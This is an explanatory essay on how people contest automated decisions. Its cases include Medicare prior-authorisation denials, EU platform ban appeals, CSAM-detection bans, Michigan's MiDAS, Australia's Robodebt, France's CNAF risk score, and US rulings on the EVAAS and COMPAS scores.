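Since January 2026, plans have had to give specific reasons for denying prior authorisation. They must answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and publish overall figures each year, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. These rules do not require a plan to tell a patient or her doctor that software contributed to a denial. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that staff refused to show patients and doctors their nH Predict reports, calling the information proprietary.

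CMS told Medicare Advantage plans in February 2024 that software may assist a decision, but that the decision must take account of the individual patient's circumstances. A plan cannot use a predicted length of stay to justify ending a patient's care unless someone has reassessed her condition. She will find it hard to tell whether her plan followed this rule, because a denial letter saying she no longer needs skilled care could be based on a reassessment or only on a prediction. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that patient groups have accused some plans of leaving decisions entirely to AI tools and have criticised the lack of transparency.

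### Winning on the medical records alone

Suppose software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing facility, and her plan stops paying after day 16. Her therapist's notes show that she still cannot get out of bed without help and needs therapy every day. An independent reviewer who applies Medicare's criteria to those notes could restore her coverage without knowing about the prediction.

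A patient appealing a Medicare Advantage denial is in a stronger position than the loan applicant whose recorded debt had a misplaced zero, who still faces a secret formula after proving her real debt. Medicare's coverage rules are public, and the patient's condition is in her own records. The software's estimate is not part of those rules, so the patient does not have to prove it wrong.

The appeal still takes time and requires a doctor willing to help, and the patient may be too ill to find either. Winning also doesn't change the software. The plan can send another notice later in the same stay, and the next patient with a broken hip may get the same 16-day prediction.

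A patient's own records cannot reveal a pattern across patients. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. There may be a medical reason for some of this gap, but a resident who appealed would not know the gap existed. If a tool consistently underestimated how long people who live alone need to recover, each of them could win her appeal without anyone noticing the fault. Finding it would take many patients' records or access to the tool.

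### WISeR, a trial in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 CMS extended prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It applies in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Six private companies review the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

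Early results mostly concern delays. At the University of Washington's medical system, approvals used to take one day for urgent requests and three for others, but by April they took 15 to 20 days, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

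The public learned more only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that the group released in September, including reports of widespread delays and harm to patients. Many of these are complaints from providers, so they do not show how common the problems were. Letters released in October are stronger evidence because they come from CMS. Between January and March, the agency challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson). The pilot continues after the Senate voted along party lines in July against ending it, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*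 (Olsen, 2026).

No overturn rate for WISeR appears to be public. In a June letter, lawmakers complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026).

Such figures would matter because CMS pays the companies based on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so a company can earn money from a denial. It loses that payment if the patient wins an appeal, which should discourage wrong denials. But if WISeR appeals followed the 2022 pattern in traditional Medicare, patients would contest 64 of every 1,000 denials and win 18. A company would then lose its payment on fewer than 2% of its denials.

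## Appeals against content removals and account bans

A Medicare patient can win an appeal with her own medical records, but a user banned from a social media platform may need the post that led to the ban, which often only the platform still has. In the European Union, the user can take the dispute to an independent body, which asks the platform for the post. If the platform does not send it, the body may decide in the user's favour without reviewing the ban, and the platform can ignore the decision.

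### From a statement of reasons to a dispute body

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles users to a statement of reasons and lets them complain to the platform or take the dispute to an outside body. Article 17 (Council of the European Union, 2022) applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account because it considers the user's content illegal or against its terms. The platform must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether software found the content or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. The article does not require the platform to send the user a copy of the post.

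Platforms and users disagree about how much detail a platform must give in the statement explaining its decision. In a complaint against Facebook, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, argued that the statement must identify the specific content and give enough facts for the user to judge which remedies to use.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform cannot leave them entirely to software. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified body of their choice, which must normally decide within 90 days and charge them nothing or a nominal fee. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but it cannot impose a binding settlement. Users can go to court at any stage. People who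 reported someone else's post have the same rights if the platform leaves it up.

The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies, which cover different platforms, languages and subjects. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced another in June 2026 (*Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*).

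### How much of the deciding is automated

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, but also recorded making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their periodic reports, yet labelled none of their individual decisions as fully automated. If users receive the same labels, a Facebook user can't rely on them to tell whether a person looked at her post.

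The totals conflict too. In its report, YouTube counts almost 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against users' content under its terms, while the database contains about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two sets of figures through partly separate processes.

### Complaints to the platform

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' latest reports, for the second half of 2025, and finds a higher rate. The platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided (39.1%). TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop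 SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but gave no outcomes for them.

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a self-graded error rate, but it covers only the decisions that people contested. TikTok's figures allow a rough comparison of reversals with all its decisions. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and receiving about 15.4 million complaints. For every 1,000 actions, it received about 60 complaints and reversed about 28 decisions. It also reported 97.6% precision for its automated moderation, which means that 24 of every 1,000 items the software flagged did not break the rules. That is slightly fewer than the 28 reversals, even though most users never complained. The precision figure therefore looks optimistic, although the numbers don't cover exactly the same decisions, because some complaints concern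 human decisions or posts that TikTok left up.

An appeal is also of limited use if users cannot explain their posts. In October 2025, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram do not allow users to challenge decisions effectively. RTÉ reported that the appeal forms did not appear to let users add explanations or supporting evidence. Without these, a reviewer has only the post that the software assessed and may miss, for example, that the user was quoting an insult to condemn it.

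Platforms can stop processing complaints from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, nearly all of those Maynard found. Some of these users were probably abusing the system, but others may have complained repeatedly because they did not know what they had done wrong. The totals don't show how many users were in each group.

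### Decisions on the merits and decisions by default

Maynard counted 14,989 cases sent to dispute bodies in the same six months, only about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 cases and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. That percentage includes cases in which the body never received the content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) separates them. The centre, a dispute body in Dublin, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It asks the platform for the disputed content and may issue a default decision in the user's favour if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. The table shows the centre's decisions from April 2025 to March 2026.

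| Dispute | Default decisions | Decided after review | Overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left up | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

If default decisions count as wins, users won 88% of these cases. They won 59% when the centre could see the content, and 35% in disputes over suspended accounts. Even the 35% may be misleading, because platforms may find it easier or more attractive to send the centre a post when the violation is obvious.

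The number of disputes the centre reviews depends on whether its staff can get the evidence themselves. When a platform leaves a reported post up, they can often open the link and read it. After an account is suspended, they depend on the platform to send the content, which Meta did in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile.

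Defaults have become more common as people have brought more disputes about bans. According to RTÉ, users won more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions in the centre's first report, in October 2025, and about two thirds of those wins were defaults. Defaults therefore made up roughly half of all decisions, compared with 72% in the later report.

A review can work well when the reviewer receives the evidence. TikTok suspended a Romanian user in early 2025 for alleged hate speech. The centre received the post in May, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account, which TikTok did.

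### What a default rule does to the incentive to withhold evidence

Courts sometimes rule against a party that refuses to produce evidence, because the party would otherwise gain by hiding it. This works if losing is worse for the party than disclosing the evidence. The dispute bodies cannot enforce their decisions, so losing by default may do the platform very little harm.

Suppose restoring a suspended account would cost a platform 100 units, finding and sending the post would cost 5, and the platform has a 35% chance of losing a review. If it had to obey every decision, withholding the post would cost 100 and sending it would cost 5 + 35 = 40 on average, so it would send the post. If it could ignore all decisions, withholding would cost nothing and sending would cost 5. The incentive to withhold is strongest for a platform that obeys decisions on the merits but ignores defaults, since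 withholding would save it 40 on average.

Fees do little to change this. The platform pays them if the user wins, and a user who loses normally does not have to reimburse the platform. Publicity may matter more, because platforms must report the share of decisions they implement, and the DSA lists implementing them as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create.

Platforms differ widely in how often they comply with dispute bodies' decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that employs two of the article's authors. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's conclusion in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's did in about 13%. These rates include cases in which the body agreed with the platform, so users got what they wanted less often, in 69% of cases at TikTok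 and less than 7% at Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe still does not get consistent information about whether platforms comply with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented.

User Rights has the same trouble getting content from platforms. In decisions about restricted content where it expected platforms to send the material, they failed to supply the necessary information 66% of the time, and User Rights decided nearly all of those cases in the user's favor. More encouragingly, platforms settled 35.8% of its completed cases by correcting their decision early in the proceedings, so those users did not need a ruling.

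A default also gives the user less than a reasoned decision would. She can't show a judge that an expert examined her post and found it acceptable, and the platform learns nothing about its software. If she kept a copy of the post, the body could review that instead, but it might not be able to tell whether the copy was genuine. The platform could fix this by including a hash of the removed post in its statement of reasons. But someone banned without being told which post broke the rules wouldn't know which copy to send.

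If every default decision were binding, a platform's failure to respond could lead to the removal of lawful speech. When someone disputes a platform's decision to leave a post up, a default harms the post's author, who may not know about the case. The centre reduces this risk by reading the post through its link when it can.

A better rule would temporarily restore a suspended account if the platform misses the deadline, unless it can show a serious risk such as fraud. Regulators could also treat repeated withholding as a breach of the duty of good faith. Tar (2026) reports in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement* that platforms, dispute bodies and regulators began discussing common standards in 2026, and that a study for the Commission covers data-sharing and whether outcomes can be enforced.

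### Bans for suspected child abuse material

An accusation of sharing child sexual abuse material is among the most damaging a platform can make and the hardest to contest. The platform cannot send the user the image as evidence, because distributing it is a crime. Appeals Centre Europe does not accept these disputes. A few other bodies on the Commission's list cover offences against minors, but they face the same legal obstacle to receiving the image.

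Platforms find known abuse images with perceptual hashing. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture. The platform compares each uploaded picture's hash with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Platforms keep the lists, and often the method, secret so that offenders cannot test pictures against them and alter the ones that match. Two unrelated pictures occasionally have similar hashes, and this secrecy prevents a user from checking whether that happened to her. To find new abuse images, platforms use classifiers trained to recognise abuse from a picture's content.

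US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. About 20% contained actual abuse material, and police classed about 11% as false positives. These figures cover all referrals, so they avoid the selection problem of an overturn rate, which covers only decisions that were appealed. However, they don't show how many account bans were mistaken.

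Kashmir Hill described one wrongful ban in The New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number. He appealed and explained that he had taken the photos for a doctor, but Google refused to restore the account.

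The San Francisco police obtained the contents of the father's account, investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. He appealed again with the police report, and Google rejected that appeal too. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same story. Google stood by its decisions in both cases.

The father in San Francisco could contest his ban without seeing the secret classifier. He could work out which pictures had caused it, and like the loan applicant with the misplaced zero, he knew something that was missing from the file. The fact that mattered was that a nurse had requested the pictures, which a reviewer could not learn from the pictures alone. He gave Google this fact and the conclusion of a neutral investigator who had seen everything, but no rule required Google to consider either.

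In July 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had banned for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored three users' accounts after BBC journalists contacted its press office. Such cases show that serious errors happen and that ordinary appeals can miss them, but not how often. Suing is rarely a realistic alternative in the United States, where platforms have broad immunity for moderation decisions.

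While police may still be investigating a suspect, a platform has a good reason not to tell him what it found, because he could destroy evidence. That reason no longer applies once police have cleared him. The platform could then give him the name and upload time of the flagged file without sending the image, and have a new reviewer consider his explanation and the police report. This would reveal nothing about the hash list and little about the classifier.

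### Apple's abandoned design

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known abuse images that would have hidden the result even from the user's own phone. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with an encrypted list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that does not reveal to the phone which photos match. It would then attach an encrypted voucher to every photo, whether or not it matched.

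Apple could read the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had reached about 30 matches. An employee would then check small copies of those pictures before Apple closed the account and reported the user.

The design protected the privacy of users with few or no matches, even from Apple, and kept the hash list secret from everyone. But users could not have tested the system for errors, and Apple did not plan to tell them which photos had matched. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's devices and made unrelated pictures with identical hashes. Apple argued that its threshold and human review would prevent such collisions from causing wrongful bans. After widespread criticism, much of it about the possibility that governments could add other kinds of images to the list, Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

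### What AI companies publish about bans

AI companies also ban users, often after a classifier has flagged their conversations, but they publish much less about appeals than social media platforms do. OpenAI's child-safety figures give the number of reports it made to NCMEC (75,027 in the first half of 2025), but not how many of the people it banned appealed or got their accounts back.

Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. That is about one reversal for every 850 bans. Only 3.6% of banned users appealed, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 39.1% of the complaints that Maynard counted at large platforms.

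The low success rate could mean that Anthropic's bans are very accurate, perhaps because many banned accounts belong to spammers who know why they were banned. It could also mean that users don't know what to argue. The company's public descriptions of its classifiers are general, so a banned user can't learn from them which conversation triggered the ban or how the software classified it. The totals also combine bans for all reasons, from fraud to child safety, and the chance of a mistake probably differs among them.

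## Benefit fraud accusations in Michigan and Australia

Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the unappealed bans were mistaken. Organisations rarely check such cases, but Michigan did. The state used software to accuse unemployed people of fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. It later reviewed the accusations that nobody had appealed and withdrew about 70% of them. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a miscalculation similar to Michigan's and continued for more than two years after a tribunal member held the method unlawful.

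### How MiDAS turned a discrepancy into fraud

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) after the 2008 recession, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a University of Michigan (2024) explainer. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that MiDAS cost $47 million and also searched claims from up to six years earlier.

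The software looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had told the agency. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a person's right to benefits depended on weekly earnings, so the agency often spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight, this method showed him earning $500 every week. He therefore appeared to have hidden wages for eight weeks in which he had earned nothing.

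In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against agency officials and contractors, a federal appeals court described the next steps as the claimants alleged them. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, but did not tell her what had raised the suspicion. She had ten days to reply. If she did not, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Some replies also led to a fraud finding.

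Many people never saw the questionnaire. Someone who has found work has little reason to log in to an unemployment account, especially about a six-year-old claim. The agency treated a person's failure to respond as proof that she meant to cheat, although an unread message would explain it equally well. It then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. A person accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

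### What the state found in the cases nobody appealed

Accused people who appealed usually won. The state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Two months later the auditor reported that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, which kept them from appealing in time.

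The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from a partial review at the end of 2016. The agency had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The full review, published in August 2017, covered everyone who had received a fraud penalty in the period under review and had not appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

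| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. If fraud findings were also upheld in 8% of those cases, appeals corrected about 4,600 accusations and the review corrected nearly ten times as many. People who appealed were somewhat more likely to be right than people who did not, but most people with a winning case had never appealed. In Michigan, at least, the high overturn rate was a reasonable indication that many of the remaining accusations were also wrong.

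A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the fraud accusation, but the person could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone.

Investigators made fewer mistakes than the software, though they used the same wage figures and the software may have sent them a different kind of case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report by the Michigan agency on cases with some staff involvement, attributed 72% of reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Another 15% resulted from information that the agency obtained by contacting claimants, which it could have done before accusing them.

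### The rulings in Michigan and the settlement

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, a few months after claimants sued it in federal court. In the agreement that ended the suit, the agency promised clearer forms and said it would keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

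Compensation took much longer. In a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that the claimants had missed the six-month deadline to sue. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the state took someone's money, not when it sent the notice of fraud. In July 2022 the court held 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million that October. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) said that all the legal issues had been decided by then.

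The claimants complained that the state had seized their pay and tax refunds before giving them a fair chance to respond, and none of these rulings depended on how accurate the software was.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's scheme began in 2015. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits and had annual income figures from the tax office, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. The department that ran the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes the method. Kyrou was then president of the tribunal that heard appeals over these debts.

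A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the 13 fortnights that remain, reports this truthfully and receives the full A$500 each time. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the department calculates:

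assumed income per fortnight = 13,000 / 26 = 500

assumed benefit due = 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 325

alleged overpayment = 13 × (500 − 325) = 2,275

She owes nothing, but the department asks her for A$2,275, plus a 10% "recovery fee" because it assumed the overpayment was her fault. The method is accurate for someone whose pay never varies, but many of the people who must report their income to the benefits agency are casual and part-time workers, whose pay often changes.

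Before Robodebt, officials looked at the largest discrepancies and often asked employers for details. Under the scheme, the department gave recipients a figure and left them to disprove it. If they did not answer, or the department was not satisfied with their explanation, it treated the averaged figure as their income and raised the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, noted that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to account for pay they had received years before.

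The woman in the example would need old payslips showing that she had earned the whole A$13,000 by the middle of the year. No payslips existed for the months when she did not work. The department could have settled the matter by using its legal powers to get the dates from her employer, but it had stopped using those powers for this purpose.

The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court judgment on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

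### Hundreds of tribunal decisions that nobody published

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The challenge to averaging therefore succeeded in about 79% of these decisions. The roughly 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people against whom the department raised an unlawful debt, but this is not an appeal rate, because the counts leave out other appeals and the department's internal reviews.

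In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. Carney then gave the clearest ruling on averaging, holding that it could not prove an overpayment and was unlawful.

The claimant in that case won, but the scheme continued. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The department could have asked the second tier to reconsider adverse Robodebt decisions, but second-tier decisions usually became public, and it never asked. In May 2018 the department was advised internally not to challenge one such decision because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". It accepted each defeat and kept using averaging, on the ground that not every tribunal member had rejected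 it.

This arrangement was especially hard on other appellants. A woman whose hearing was a year after Carney's ruling could not have known about it, and the department did not tell the tribunal, although it had a duty to do so as a government litigant. Some appellants in the 114 decisions that accepted averaging might have won if they could have cited the 431 that did not.

Senior officials may not have known either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read Carney's decision and told the Royal Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even without reading them all, the branch would have noticed the pattern if it had counted its losses by reason.

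The scheme ended after people went to court, where judgments are public and the department could not ignore them. But the department could still avoid a ruling by cancelling the debt of the person suing. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, it recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the dispute. The department also dropped the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but she continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful.

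Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report similar outcomes elsewhere in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. In the 43 disputes over AI systems they examined, successes were often partial or reversible. They advise campaigners to treat getting a victory implemented as a separate stage. They chose well-documented disputes, so their study does not measure how common these outcomes are.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new tribunal's president must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions or policy implications, and report recurring faults to ministers. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend. Kyrou thinks these powers would have forced action on Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling by the senior panel by offering to settle. Publishing how many debts a department cancels after an appeal, and why, would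 make that tactic easier to spot.

### What Australia has paid

The government refunded the money and in 2021 agreed to pay about A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission then made thousands of internal documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers did not have when they settled. The documents supported a new allegation that particular officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly disregarded that possibility. The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

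On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people had registered, and the total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The two settlements differed mainly in what the claimants could prove about the officials, and they could prove little while the documents were secret.

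People who paid the department an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. People who paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. *New robodebt class action settlement*, which the benefits agency Services Australia updated in October 2026, lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028.

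People get nothing if they answered the department's letter with their real income and the department based their debt on it, because the department did not use averaging to calculate what they owed.

### What a valid proof would have shown

If both governments had committed to their rules in advance and attached a zero-knowledge proof of procedural regularity to every demand, the woman who received a demand for A$2,275 could have checked that the department divided her annual income by 26 and applied the benefit formula correctly. The department did both, so the proof would have been valid even though the method was unlawful.

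Much the same applies to Michigan. A proof would have confirmed that the software spread the wages over 13 weeks and that no reply arrived within ten days. It might also have exposed a smaller group of fraud findings made against the agency's own rule, which requires an overpayment. In 5% of the reversals it analysed in May 2017, the agency found that the person had not been overpaid. If the original file already showed this, the fraud finding broke the rule. But the overpayment may have disappeared only when reviewers corrected the figures, and the agency's report does not settle which happened.

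A more useful proof would have shown that the department held an income figure for every fortnight, since Australian law generally required it to use a person's actual income in each one. Had that proof been required, the department could not have sent this woman the demand, because it did not have all her figures. But someone would first have had to translate the law into a rule that a computer can check, and the department had already disregarded its lawyers' reading of that law.

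Letting people see the rule might have worked better than proving that the department followed it. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. A sealed commitment to the formula would not have exposed that false statement. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that departments make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

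### A French risk score and the fear of gaming

Departments that look for fraud often object that if they published their rules, cheats would study them too. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, made this argument for years about the software that helps it choose whom to investigate. The software uses data about recipients and their relatives to give each recipient a monthly score between 0 and 1 for the probability of an overpayment. The fund's benefits reach 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, according to a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. A high score leads to a check by staff and, unlike in MiDAS, does not create a debt.

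CNAF refused to release the code of the model it was using, arguing that fraudsters could plan false claims around its criteria. This is a reasonable concern about anything a claimant can easily fake, such as the timing of a declaration, but it is much weaker for criteria such as income. Earlier versions of the model, whose code CNAF did release, gave higher scores to people with low incomes. A claimant who declared a higher income to lower her score would also lower her benefit.

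The fund has since weakened its own argument for secrecy by publishing a new version of the model, which it now uses, on 15 January 2026. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the new version as more transparent. Five days after publishing it, the fund was still defending in court the secrecy of the disputed system's source code. The fund may have chosen criteria for the new model that are harder to game, and the old code could still reveal something useful if the two overlap. But the fund evidently believes it can detect overpayments with a model that anyone can read.

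Publishing the new model does little for someone the old one selected. A recipient who thinks the score singled her out because of a disability, for example, needs the version that scored her. CNAF used a 2018 model until January 2026, so that model chose the people CNAF checked in 2025. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) asked for the 2018 model on 28 January and had received no answer when it made its next submission to the court.

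In October 2024, the group and 14 other organisations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to challenge CNAF's refusal to stop the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026. According to the trade union Solidaires, the claimants say that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the model's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) explains that the claimants want the court to refer the case to the CJEU and expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have been published by early December.

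An ethics working group at CNAF warned, according to its minutes from November 2025, that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person takes part. The CJEU applied the same reasoning to credit scores in the SCHUFA case. The group also predicted that CNAF would find it hard to avoid a debate about choosing people at random. Random checks would probably find fewer overpayments per investigation, but nobody can game them, and CNAF could use them to estimate how common overpayments are among the people its model never selects.

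## Giving affected people evidence and a way to test the model

CNAF's critics are still waiting for a French court to rule on its scoring. Two American courts have already ruled on secret scores. One allowed Houston teachers who could lose their jobs over their scores to go to trial. The other rejected the appeal of a Wisconsin man whose judge had cited his score at sentencing. Neither the teachers nor the man could test the software themselves, and Stewart proposes a legal right to do so.

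### Two American rulings on secret scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated the EVAAS code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district.

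In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge in Texas considered claims by a union and nine teachers. An older rule in that part of the country requires a school that dismisses a teacher to give its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error. The district's answers suggested that it could not do this. It did not audit the scores, conceded that no teacher could recalculate her own, and did not promptly correct scores it knew to be wrong. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

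The judge refused to dismiss the claim that the secrecy denied teachers due process, which left that claim to go to trial, Courthouse News Service reported. He did not find that any particular score was wrong. The district settled in October 2017, three years after the lawsuit began, according to Education Week (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the firing of teachers over these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

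In the Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according to ProPublica.

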